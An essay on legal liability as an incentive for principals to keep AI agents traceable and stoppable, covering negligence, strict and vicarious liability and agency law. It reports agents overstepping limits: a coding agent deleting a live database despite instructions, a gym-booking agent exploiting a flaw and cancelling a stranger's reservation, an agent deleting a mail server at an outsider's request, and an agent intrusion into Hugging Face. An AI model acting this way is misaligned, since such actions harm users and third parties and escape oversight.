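# Liability of users and operators for their AI agents as a reason to keep the agents attributable and under control

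## What it means to tether an AI agent, and why liability might do it

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. It compensates victims, and it also helps prevent harm, because people who expect to pay for accidents take more care to avoid them. A proposal in law and economics applies this preventive effect to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by taking actions such as running code, using websites and accounts, or spending money. If the people who use, run or build an agent must pay for the harm it does, they will have a reason to keep it identifiable, limited and stoppable.

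The proposal holds people liable because the agent itself cannot be. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II*, a lawyers' guide to the American rules, notes that AI agents cannot pay fines or damages or appear in court. Aaron Rieke, a former official of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an audience in Washington, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company" (quoted in Keith 2026, *Panel*).

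### The people behind an agent

A principal is any human or company on whose behalf, or through whose decision, an AI agent acts. American agency law, the body of rules on people who act for others, defines the word more narrowly, as someone who agrees that another shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the other must also consent. Software can hardly consent, so writers on AI use the term more broadly. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses it for both the humans who make AI agents and the humans who use them.

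An agent usually has up to three principals. The user gives it a task. The operator, which many sources call the "deployer", configures and runs it and sets its permissions. The developer is the company that trained the underlying model.

An accident in April 2026 involved a user, an operator and a developer. The user was PocketOS, which sells software to car-rental businesses. Its coding agent came from Cursor, which makes AI programming tools and so comes closest to being the operator. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a model developed by Anthropic. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent was doing a routine job in the company's test environment when it hit a mismatch in its login credentials. It tried to fix the problem without being asked and deleted the live business's database, although its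 instructions forbade destructive commands unless somebody explicitly asked for one. The loss also affected the car-rental firms, whose businesses depended on the same data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*.

Most of this comes from Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, who has an obvious interest in who gets blamed. He blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the cloud host, Railway, let a single command erase a storage volume without asking for confirmation, the backups were on that same volume, and the agent's access tokens let it reach the live environment from the test one. Setting permissions is the operator's job, but here several companies seem to have shared it, and none did all of it.

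One person can also be both user and operator. In August 2026 the Australian press reported on a man who had asked his personal agent to book a sold-out gym class. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that anyone can run on their own machine, connected to Anthropic's Claude, so the man was both its user and its operator. According to The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*, the agent found a flaw in the booking software and reserved classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. The man then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. It cancelled the reservation of the stranger in first place, which moved the man from fourth to third, and it could not undo this when he told it to.

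### What a tether consists of

An agent is tethered when others can trace it to an identifiable principal and that principal can limit and stop it. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, uses "untethered" for an agent whose actions nobody can meaningfully trace to an accountable person or institution, which covers only the first condition. An agent can meet one condition without the other. Everybody knew whose agent had cancelled the stranger's reservation, but its owner had not approved the cancellation. A fraudster may fully control an agent that no victim will ever trace to him.

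Tracing an agent to its owner starts with an identifier. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes that the owner and the agent each have a digital identifier, and that the owner issue the agent a credential that others cannot forge. The credential names the agent and lists what it may do and for how long. The design records ownership, which determines who answers for the agent, separately from delegation, which grants a power that expires automatically at the end of the period, or sooner if the owner revokes it because the agent has begun to misbehave. How much such an identifier should reveal is unsettled. A workshop at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center asked whether agents should have "license plates", and with what degree of anonymity.

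An identifier is of limited use without a log of which agent took which action, when, and on whose authority. If a task passes through dozens of agents, and some no longer exist when someone investigates, the log may be the only way to connect a harmful step with a person.

Controlling an agent starts with limiting what it is permitted to do. The Australian government's cyber agency, ASD (2026), responded to the gym affair by advising individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and have a human review and approve their actions, especially when other people's services are involved. The permissions must also specify whose instructions the agent follows. In one experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent with unrestricted access to its machine's command line deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge.

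The last requirement is a stop that works. In the PocketOS case, the deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for any supervisor to stop. Before an act that nobody can reverse, the agent must therefore have to request confirmation, with no means of skipping that step.

All of these measures burden the principal. Identifiers and logs cost money, since somebody must issue the identifiers, store the logs and occasionally read them. Confirmation steps take time. The largest loss is probably autonomy, which is what the customer was paying for. Someone who must approve every step of a gym booking saves little effort by using an agent. Arbel and colleagues describe handing over decisions as the entire point of delegation, and Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls agents that run for hours unsupervised "the whole selling point". *Agents of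 Chaos* concedes that restricting autonomy removes some of an agent's value, but treats the restriction as critical wherever nobody is supervising the agent.

PocketOS had good reason to accept these burdens even without legal pressure, since the data it lost was largely its own. The gym user had much less reason, because his agent's misconduct got him a place and the loss fell on a stranger. Liability matters most for harms like this, because it makes someone who could have prevented the loss pay for it.

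### Three ways of owing money

The law can send that bill on different terms, and the terms affect how hard a principal will try.

Under negligence liability, people must pay for harm they cause only if they took less care than the law requires. A driver who runs over a pedestrian while reading a text message is liable, but a careful driver generally is not liable if the brakes fail without warning. In Keith's summary of the test, the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognises.

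Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm caused, however much care one took. The keeper of an escaped tiger must pay for the harm it does, even if the locks were good. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests a law for AI agents modelled on a British statute of this type, the Animals Act 1971. A user who knew of the danger and lost control of the agent would be liable for any harm that followed. The paper also notes a difficulty with requiring knowledge of the danger. Everyone knows that tigers are dangerous, but a user can hardly know that a particular agent is dangerous if it departs from the user's aims only occasionally and at random.

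Vicarious liability is a duty to pay for a wrong done by another. If a bakery's van driver knocks down a cyclist on a delivery round, the bakery pays the cyclist, even though its managers did nothing wrong. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* reports an argument by Daniel Gervais, a law professor, and John Nay, a fellow at a Stanford legal-technology centre, that the law could attribute an AI agent's conduct to its principal without first making the agent a legal person.

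Which of these should govern AI agents is disputed, and present law leans towards the mildest. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo thinks American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers, at least while judges regard the technology as socially useful. He does expect negligence law to push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Legislators may want to go further. A bill that two US senators announced in October 2026 would expose those who build and run agents to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something.

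### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, who lectures at Harvard Law School, has worked out with the computer scientist Joshua Joseph and the law professor Jonathan Zittrain a picture of what is at stake. They call it the canine agentic framework. It sorts AI systems by two measures: how dangerous they are, and how "domesticated", which means whether a responsible party exists and can control them. Weinstock's starting point, in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), is that a person bitten by a Pomeranian knows whom to sue, while a person bitten by a wolf has nobody. The examples below come from that interview and from Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*

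| Class | Danger | Accountable owner | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | Air Canada's chatbot, which offered a customer a discount that the airline did not want to honour |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | Military AI; a system that ranks patients in an emergency room |
| Fox | Low | No | An agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code; an open-source model in thousands of altered copies |
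| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, with no owner in sight |

Liability already works for the agents in the top half of the table. Clayton Utz's *The Secret Agent* notes that a tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages and refused to treat its chatbot as a separate legal entity. The table's classes follow medieval English practice, in which owners answered for their dangerous dogs, while people tolerated foxes and hunted down wolves. Weinstock and his colleagues would have governments keep dangerous, ownerless agents, the equivalent of wolves, away from anything important, without insisting on exterminating them. Weinstock also proposes that agents carry digital "dog tags" or "collars", standardised data that identify the agent and its owner, permissions, capabilities and authority. A bank's website could turn away any agent without a collar, and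 a shop might let an agent browse but not buy.

An agent can move from one class to another. Weinstock compares an agent that somebody started for a task, forgot about and never switched off to a stray dog. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), which deals with agents whose principals have died, owners are liable for harm done by their animals, but nobody is liable for harm done by feral ones, and legislators made abandonment a crime to police the change from owned to feral. Without such a rule, a dog owner who feared a lawsuit could avoid liability by letting the dog loose.

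The framework's weakness is that "domesticated" combines the two conditions of tethering, attribution and control. Harvard Magazine gives the OpenAI agents that broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026 as one version of the wolf scenario, yet Pearson points out that Hugging Face would know whom to sue. Those agents had an owner but had escaped its control, so they don't fit neatly into any row of the table.

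### The proposal as a chain

Put in order, the proposal needs four things to hold.

1. Somebody traces the harm to a principal.
2. That principal has the means to pay.
3. The liability rule covers what the agent did.
4. The principal, expecting all this, tethers the agent in advance.

The fourth link comes before the other three in time. The incentive can work without anyone winning a lawsuit, as long as the principal believes that one would succeed. A break in any of the first three links gives the principal a reason to stop believing this.

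Tracing can fail even when nobody is hiding. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 whose owner taps "Yes" when an assistant offers to speed up the internet connection. The assistant launches seventeen copies of itself, which bring in cheaper agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The agents that probed the neighbouring routers have long since shut down, and no company recognises the one that approved the connection. The household lacks what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, a reliable link from an AI agent's action to a responsible human. They compare it to the rules that make banks establish who their customers are. The proposal is partly circular, because liability is supposed to help make agents traceable but cannot work until they are traceable to some degree.

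The second link breaks when the principal is easy to find but has no assets to pay a claim. Pearson mentions the case of a shell company that formally owns the agent.

The third can break because agents do things that no human chose. *Acting with AI* (2026) says the difficulty for accident law is harm that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. The gym user asked for a better place in the queue, and the agent found the way to get it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that owners may escape liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw the particular decision. They would then keep the benefits of the agent while outsiders bore the risk.

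A principal who fully expects to pay for an agent's harm must also be able to prevent it. Arbel and colleagues doubt that principals will always be able to. They expect capable agents sometimes to do harm without asking or informing any human, so they would have the law penalise the agents directly, through companies that humans own and AIs run. While principals can still control their agents, how much they do to keep control depends on what the tether costs and how large a payment it helps them avoid.

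## How liability changes what a principal does

Tethering an agent has a yearly cost, k, which includes the value of the autonomy that the agent loses. The agent also has some chance, p, of doing harm in a given year, and the harm has a size in dollars, L. Multiplying p by L gives the expected harm, which is the average yearly loss over a long run of years. Leaving aside its ordinary expenses, the agent then costs

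k + p·L

a year. The principal can work out this sum with the tether and without it, and choose the cheaper course.

In an invented example, a company runs one agent that could cause $1,000,000 of harm (L). Without a tether, the company spends nothing on control (k) and the chance of harm (p) is 2% a year, so the expected total cost, k + pL, is $20,000 a year. A tether costs $4,000 a year and lowers the chance of harm to 1%, so the total is $4,000 plus $10,000, or $14,000. Counting everyone's losses, tethering saves $6,000 a year.

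The company has little reason to count other people's losses unless the law makes it. If it owes nothing for harm to strangers, it saves $4,000 a year by leaving the agent untethered, and the strangers lose an extra $10,000. Under strict liability it pays for the harm either way, so it tethers the agent because doing so cuts its total cost from $20,000 to $14,000. This assumes that victims trace every harm to the company and collect in full, and that the company has not lost control of the agent.

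Even then, a principal will pay for a tether only up to the expected harm it prevents, which in the example is $10,000 a year. If the tether cost $12,000, perhaps because customers were paying for an agent that works through the night without asking anyone, the company would leave the agent loose and expect to pay $20,000 in damages. This would also be cheaper for everyone together, since tethering the agent would cost $22,000, counting the tether and the $10,000 of harm it doesn't prevent. Anyone who wants agents tethered because of dangers for which no court will ever award damages needs something besides liability.

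### Strict liability and negligence

Suppose courts accept tethering as "due care", meaning all the care that negligence law requires. The company's own yearly cost then depends on the liability rule as follows.

| Rule | Bill if it tethers | Bill if it does not | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $4,000 | $0 | Leaves the agent untethered |
| Negligence | $4,000 | $20,000 | Tethers |
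| Strict liability | $14,000 | $20,000 | Tethers |

The $20,000 in the negligence row may be too high. A victim normally has to show that the carelessness caused the injury, and half of the untethered agent's accidents would have happened even with a tether. If courts could tell which accidents those were, a careless company would expect to pay $10,000. It would still tether its agent, because tethering costs only $4,000.

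Negligence and strict liability therefore produce the same tether, but under negligence the victims bear the remaining $10,000 of expected harm. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, explains why this matters using a driver who always takes due care and so never pays for an accident under negligence. He considers only his own enjoyment when deciding how much to drive, although every extra mile adds to the danger for pedestrians. In Shavell's model, courts examine how carefully he drove but not how much he drove, which Shavell calls his level of activity. Under strict liability the driver pays for the pedestrians' losses, so he goes out only when the trip is worth more to him than the payments he expects to make.

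Now suppose the agent is worth only $9,000 a year to the company. Under negligence, the company spends $4,000 on the tether, gains $5,000 and runs the agent. The agent's victims lose $10,000 a year on average, so running it causes a net loss of $5,000. Under strict liability, the company would face costs of $14,000 and would switch the agent off. The same is true of any agent worth between $4,000 and $14,000 a year. Many agents could fall into that range, since a firm that has set up one agent can often start fifty more at little expense.

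When a company sells its agents' services, the liability rule affects the price. Shavell gives the example of taxi drivers: if careful drivers don't have to pay for accidents, competition pushes fares below the true cost of a ride and people take too many taxis. In a competitive market, an operator liable only for negligence would pass on the $4,000 to its customers, while a strictly liable operator would have to pass on the full $14,000.

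Courts could correct part of this by demanding more care than is worthwhile in itself. Shavell finds that, on fairly weak assumptions, the best standard of due care under negligence is higher than the level of care that would be best if the law could also control activity. In the invented example, suppose courts required a human to review every action, which added $6,000 to the yearly cost and lowered p from 1% to 0.5%. The review prevents only $5,000 of harm, so it does not pay for itself. It does raise the cost of careful use to $10,000, so nobody would run the agent worth $9,000. However, each company with a more valuable agent would spend $1,000 a year more on review than the review saves in harm. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), which uses agency law as a guide to the liability of those who design, deploy and supervise agents, raises another concern, which is that a higher legal standard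 for agents built for a particular field might shift their development to companies with fewer resources and make the agents less safe.

Liability for negligence also depends on what a victim can prove. Shavell (2018) observes that drivers may text under a negligence rule because they expect that nobody can prove it, whereas a strictly liable driver pays for the harm either way and so has reason to put the phone away. Much of the care in supervising an agent is just as hard to prove. A court can see that a company kept logs and had an employee click "approve" before each risky step, but it can hardly establish whether the employee read what he was approving.

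The victim must also show that the harm was foreseeable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, and that the user can foresee only some of them, such as the steps the task obviously requires. If a court finds the harm unforeseeable, a principal without a tether pays nothing, and one who bought a tether has wasted $4,000. The paper predicts that negligence will become more useful as the typical misdeeds of agents become common knowledge.

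These arguments favour strict liability, but it can make victims careless, because people who expect full compensation have less reason to protect themselves. The gym agent of August 2026 got in through a flaw in the booking software, and a software company that could recover all such losses from the agents' owners might be slower to fix flaws. The usual remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, under which careless victims lose their claim. Shavell shows that this restores the victims' care but gives them no reason to limit their own activity. He also proves that no liability rule based on the two sides' care and the harm done can give both sides the right incentives, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. The choice of rule therefore depends on whose activity it is more important to restrain. For AI agents, that is probably the activity of the people who run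 them, since few would want a gym to take fewer online bookings to give agents less to tamper with.

*Acting with AI* favors strict or product liability where the AI system works as a bounded tool and a defect causes the harm. Where a human and an AI planned something together over many steps, and courts can reconstruct how, it prefers an inquiry into the interaction. It concedes that strict liability serves victims better where evidence of the interaction is genuinely unavailable. Such a rule would give principals a further reason to keep logs, because a principal without them could not argue that it had been careful.

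American courts may be reluctant to go even that far. According to *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, the 2018 paper in which Shavell discusses texting drivers, they generally impose strict liability only if an activity is both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell thinks the second condition is a mistake. If courts keep it, the case for applying strict liability to AI agents will weaken as the agents become more common.

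### The employer's powers and the principal's

In the example the company lowers p directly, by buying a tether. An employer usually cannot do this and has to get its employees to take care. In *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984), Alan Sykes worked out when it helps to make the employer pay for an employee's wrongs. He argues that it makes no difference if the employee could pay any judgment in full and the two can easily agree between themselves who bears the cost. If the employee could not pay and the employer is not liable, part of the loss stays with the victim. The employee then takes too little care, and the business looks more profitable than it is and grows too large.

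Sykes illustrates this with *Smith v. Cities Service Oil Co.* A petrol station operator poured petrol into a hot carburettor, the can caught fire, and he threw it onto the plaintiff, who suffered severe burns. He was the station's eleventh operator in less than seven years, had little or no insurance, and filed for bankruptcy about eight months later. The oil company owned the land and the main equipment, and had cut his rent to a dollar a month for a time because it wanted an outlet for its products. But the court treated him as an independent contractor, so the company did not have to pay. Sykes thinks making the company liable would almost certainly have been better, because the company would then have had to give its operators proper incentives or close stations that did not cover their true costs.

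Since an AI agent cannot pay damages at all, it is an extreme version of the bankrupt operator.

In Sykes's analysis, how an employer reduces its liability depends on how well it can see what its employees do. If monitoring is cheap, it orders them to take care and withholds pay or dismisses them if they do not. If constant monitoring is too expensive, it can use spot checks and audits. If it sees only the accidents, it has to reward employees who avoid them and penalise those who do not, and it may prefer employees with enough money to feel the penalty. The prospect of future work strengthens all of these measures, since an employee with a good job has more to lose than a court could take from him.

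Most of these methods rely on the employee's own interests. A principal cannot dock an AI agent's pay, and nobody would rely on the threat of dismissal to make it careful. A principal can still select, instruct, monitor and stop an AI agent, but these powers work differently than they do with an employee.

A principal can select an agent with some care by comparing models and operators and by testing the agent on copies of the principal's systems, many more times than it could test a job applicant. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), which applies principal-agent economics to AI, notes that existing law makes principals liable for "negligent hiring", meaning taking on an agent without reasonable inquiry into how it works, and for "negligent supervision".

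Instructions give a principal less control over an AI agent than over a human employee. PocketOS's agent ran a destructive command despite instructions not to. Employees have a reason to follow orders because their employer can reward obedience and punish disobedience, but a written prompt isn't backed by comparable incentives. The principal can make up for this by withholding permissions. An agent without credentials for the live database cannot delete it, however it interprets its instructions. Few employers can limit an employee's actions so completely.

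Software can easily record every command an agent runs, but someone still has to spend time reading the records, and the agent can do damage before anyone starts. Logs therefore work like Sykes's audits, in that they may reveal a dangerous habit in time to prevent the next accident.

Stopping an AI agent is like dismissing an employee, except that it has no deterrent effect. It prevents harm only if the principal can do it in time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which compares European, American and Indian law, lists the practical consequences of vicarious liability as retaining control, documenting that control and being able to terminate the agent.

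A principal who expects to pay for the harm its AI agent causes will spend money on permissions, logs and a working way to stop the agent, which help keep the agent attributable and under control. Sykes worried that employees may become less careful if they know the company will pay, and that vicarious liability can then do more harm than good where the company can neither observe them nor cheaply shift the cost back to them. AI agents avoid this problem because they have no money at stake, so making the principal pay cannot weaken their financial motive to be careful.

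How courts decide whether someone is an employee could still undo the incentive. American courts generally make employers liable for the wrongs of people whose work they control or have the right to control. Sykes warns that if courts look at what the parties agreed, a principal can escape liability by agreeing not to control the agent. He would have courts consider whether the principal was able to control the agent. If courts looked at the agreement in cases about AI agents, a company's careful records of its control would be evidence against it, and a company that left its agents uncontrolled would have a defence.

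### What happened when bars had to pay

No one has yet measured whether liability makes principals keep their AI agents attributable and under control. There is better evidence on how liability affects bars. Under American "dram shop" laws, a bar that serves someone who is already drunk or under age may have to pay for harm the customer then causes, typically while driving. Like a principal, the bar pays for someone else's conduct because it was in a position to prevent it.

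*Effects of Dram Shop Liability and Enhanced Overservice Law Enforcement Initiatives* (Rammohan, Hahn and colleagues, 2011) reviewed eleven studies of dram shop liability, which can make a business that serves alcohol liable for harm caused by an intoxicated customer. All but one compared American states over time, using statistical models to separate the effect of this liability from that of other policies. Six estimated the effect on deaths in alcohol-related road accidents, and all six found reductions, from 3.7% to 11.3% with a median of 6.4%. Two studies of self-reported binge drinking found decreases of 1.2% and 2.4%, which could be due to chance.

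The remaining study examined the effect of two lawsuits brought against Texas bars in 1983 and 1984 by families of people killed in drink-driving accidents. Both the general press and the alcohol trade press covered the suits. The researchers compared single-vehicle nighttime crashes in Texas with those in the 47 other contiguous states. Such crashes fell by 6.6% after the first suit and by a further 5.3% after the second, though the estimates are imprecise, with ranges of 0.5% to 11.3% and 0.4% to 10.1%. Two lawsuits could hardly have changed the finances of Texas bars in general, so any effect must have come mostly from other owners' fear of being sued.

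*Precaution, compensation, and threats of sanction* (Liang, Sloan and Stout, 2004) surveyed a national sample of bar owners, managers and staff. It found that staff were less likely to serve irresponsibly where the owner or manager saw a relatively high threat of a lawsuit. This was so even though bars had a commercial reason to be lax, since staff earned more for serving in ways that may lead to drunk driving and no more for serving in ways that may prevent it. A company similarly has a commercial reason to let its agent work without interruption.

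The evidence on police enforcement is less consistent. Rammohan and colleagues found only two studies of stricter policing of the same serving rules, both using actors who pretended to be drunk in bars. In a Michigan county, bars became 14.8% less likely to serve the actors than bars elsewhere, while in Washington State service to them rose by 82.6%. The reviewers judged the evidence on policing insufficient and the evidence on liability strong.

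These results support the claim that a supervising party takes more care when it has to pay. They give weaker support to the example's assumption that the tether halves the chance of harm. A fall of 6.4% is much smaller, but the two numbers measure different things. The studies cover all alcohol-related road deaths in a state, including those of people who drank at home, and they average over bars that were already careful and bars that ignored the law. The effect on deaths that followed drinking in a bar was presumably larger.

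Many of the eleven studies cover the same states in overlapping years, so together they provide less evidence than eleven independent studies would. Most of the research predates the late 1990s, when states began to cap damages and demand stronger proof. Many bars carry liability insurance, which might weaken the incentive, but the reviewers found no evidence on whether it does.

Dram-shop liability is a fault rule, since the victim must show the server knew or should have known the customer was drunk. We can therefore infer little about strict liability from this evidence. Bars are also licensed businesses at fixed addresses, which makes them much easier to sue than the unknown owner of an agent. On the other hand, a drunk driver already risks prison and his own life, and the bar's liability only adds to that. An AI agent faces no such penalties, so deterrence depends more on its principal's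 liability.

A bar knows in advance that it can be sued for serving a drunk customer, and the bartender can often see that a customer is drunk. The principal of an AI agent can't list in advance every act that could make it liable. It may have to answer for a method the agent devised on its own, depending on how far the law extends the principal's responsibility beyond what it asked for.

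## What agency law says about acts an agent was not told to do

Human agents also do things nobody asked for, and courts have been deciding for centuries when the person they work for, called the principal, must pay. In the United States, the usual starting point is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of judge-made law published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges. Courts often follow it but are not required to. Sections 7.03 to 7.08 set out when a principal must pay for harm an agent does to an outsider.

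The gym agent of August 2026 is a good test of these rules because its owner never approved what it did. He asked whether it could move him up a waiting list, and it cancelled the reservation of the stranger at the top. Suppose a human assistant had done this.

### If the assistant had been human

A principal is liable for a wrong that the agent had actual authority to commit (section 7.04). An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. Few assistants who were asked a question about a waiting list would conclude that their employer wanted them to remove someone from it. The same section covers wrongs that the principal ratifies, meaning that he later accepts them as done on his behalf. The gym user rejected the cancellation by telling the agent to undo it. If he had learned how he moved up and kept the place,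 a court might find that he had ratified the cancellation.

Section 7.07, however, makes employers vicariously liable for the wrongs of employees acting within the scope of their employment, even, in some cases, for acts the employer had forbidden. Employees are within the scope when they do their assigned work or act under the employer's control, but not when they pursue a course of their own with no intention of serving the employer. The assistant cancelled the reservation to get his employer into the class, so he was probably within the scope. He would have been outside it if he had used the same software flaw to steal the members' card numbers and buy himself a bicycle.

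Section 7.07 applies only to employees, whom the Restatement defines as agents whose principal controls, or has the right to control, how they do their work. An unpaid assistant can count as an employee. An independent contractor, such as a plumber, agrees to deliver a result and decides how to achieve it, and the customer is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs. If the gym user had hired a concierge firm that books classes for hundreds of clients by its own methods, the stranger could have sued the firm but probably not the user.

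The man could still be liable for his own carelessness. Section 7.05 covers negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent, and a customer who knew that the concierge firm had broken into other gyms' systems would have little excuse. Because this liability is for negligence, a comment to the section limits it to foreseeable harm. Section 7.06 covers duties to protect others that the law does not let anyone pass on. A landlord who has such a duty to keep the stairs safe remains liable if the builder he hired leaves a step loose. A gym member owes other members no such duty.

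Under Section 7.08, a principal is liable when outsiders reasonably believe, because of something the principal did, that an agent has authority, and the agent uses this appearance to deceive them. This applies even if the agent was not an employee. The rule doesn't help the stranger, because nobody relied on the gym assistant's word, but it would matter a good deal for agents that negotiate or sell.

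So the assistant's employer would probably have to pay under section 7.07 even though he did nothing wrong himself, but a man whose AI agent did the same thing is in a different position.

### Software as an instrument

The Restatement does not count software as an agent. Under section 1.04, only individuals, organisations, governments and other entities that can hold rights and owe obligations can be principals or agents. A comment to that section calls computer programs instrumentalities of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the legal consequences for the user are the same as with any other faulty instrument.

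Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also describes AI agents as tools under present law and thinks it is a mistake to discuss vicarious liability for them. He blames much of the demand for new law on "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that existing rules cannot apply to a sufficiently new technology. Critics say, for example, that nobody can prove what caused an opaque system's mistake. Herbosch answers that courts have faced the same difficulty in medical malpractice cases, where it can be unclear how a treatment affected a patient's recovery. He would make specific refinements, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, and otherwise leave tort law as it is.

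Herbosch's answer on foreseeability matters most for acts that nobody ordered. He concedes that nobody can predict each output of an AI system, but says the type of output is generally foreseeable. A court could therefore say that the gym user should have expected some interference with the booking system, if not the cancellation itself. This argument helps a victim less when an agent might do many kinds of things, because it is harder to say that its user should have expected the kind it did. Herbosch confines his article to "weak" AI, which performs specific tasks. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, written a year later, covers foundation models, the general-purpose models inside current agents, which work across many fields and can increasingly form and carry out complex plans.

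Courts have used the instrument approach for about half a century. In *Pompeii Estates v. Consolidated Edison* (1977), an electricity company cut off the power to an unoccupied house, and the pipes froze and burst. The judge did not let the company blame its computer, because the computer could issue instructions but not exercise discretion. An AI agent does exercise a kind of discretion, so a company might now use the same reasoning to argue that it is not liable for what its agent did.

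In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024, the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death, and it told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the website ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the website, that the company was responsible for everything on the website, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the case involved a wrong statement to a customer, which is much easier to attribute to a company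 than an act against a stranger.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California applied agency law to a software company, not to its software. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools, and all of them turned him down because of his race, age and disabilities. Workday replied that it only supplied software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed it the traditional task of rejecting applicants. She saw no reason to treat a rejection by software differently from a rejection by a person. In May 2025 a preliminary order let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged forty and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

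Under the instrument approach, courts judge only the principal's own conduct, so leaving an agent without limits is evidence of carelessness. This encourages tethering, because a company then faces the negligence rule from the invented example, under which it buys the tether. But a claimant must prove carelessness and foreseeable harm, which would be difficult for the stranger in the gym agent example.

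### Does the analogy with employees work?

Under vicarious liability, a victim does not have to prove that the principal was careless, so several scholars would extend it to AI agents by analogy. Others draw on agency law without adopting its liability rules. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, and Deven Desai, a law professor, compare a human agent's implied authority to fill gaps in his instructions with the problem of getting an AI system to do what its user meant. *Governing AI Agents* draws principles from agency law but expressly does not apply it directly.

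Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, think the analogy between AI agents and human agents fails. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas the model's trainer, its host, the maker of the agent software and the user all shape what an AI agent does. Human agents also owe their principals duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and the paper cites evidence that AI agents fail in each. In one study, most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. In another, the amount of text a model processed, which determines the bill, varied up to thirtyfold between attempts at the same coding task, so no agent could have told its principal beforehand what the job would cost.

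These are good reasons for a user to be wary. They matter less to what the user owes a stranger, because employers also pay for the wrongs of disloyal and incompetent employees. Deciding which of the people who shape an agent should count as its employer is a separate, harder problem.

The objection that does affect strangers concerns the scope of employment. Courts decide whether an employee acted outside it partly by looking for personal motives and human failings. Cheong and colleagues point out that an AI agent does not get drunk or tired and has no private errands, so courts cannot apply this test to it.

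One could instead argue from the same facts that an agent never leaves the scope of employment, because employees leave it only when they serve purposes of their own and an agent has none. The user would then be liable for everything the agent does. Ramakrishnan reads the rule more narrowly. He imagines an agent that a user sends online to buy party supplies, and that defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange. Because the fraud has nothing to do with the supplies, he thinks only a very strained reading could bring it within the scope of employment. On his reading, the gym user would probably be liable, since the cancellation served the task, but the party host would not.

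A third reading comes from *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), which Cheong and colleagues cite for another purpose. A drunk sailor returning to his government ship turned some wheels on the wall of a dry dock, which let water into the dock's tanks. The ship slid off its blocks and part of the dock sank. The sailor was not serving any purpose of the government's, but the appeals court held the government liable because harm of this general kind is a risk of running ships. A judge following that approach would ask whether unauthorised short cuts are a normal hazard of running AI agents, which would be hard to deny after the gym and PocketOS incidents. This seems the most promising reading for tethering, since it ties liability to the risks that principals take on when they use agents and does not require proof of an agent's motives.

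The choice of reading changes the company's incentive to prevent harm. In the invented example, a tether costs $4,000 a year and prevents $10,000 of expected harm. If the company pays only for acts within the scope, it buys the tether only if more than $4,000 of that harm would have fallen within the scope. The amount within the scope may be smaller than that, because a tether works largely by withholding permissions that the task doesn't require, and the harm an agent does with those permissions is the most likely to have nothing to do with the task. The narrow reading therefore gives the company the least reason to prevent acts unrelated to the task.

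### What counts as an agent's wrong

An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a wrong, so a court would have to decide whether the AI agent did. Ramakrishnan sees little difficulty where the act would be intentional if a human did it, such as hiring a hitman, because an agent that pursues ends in the service of its goals has intentions in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious.

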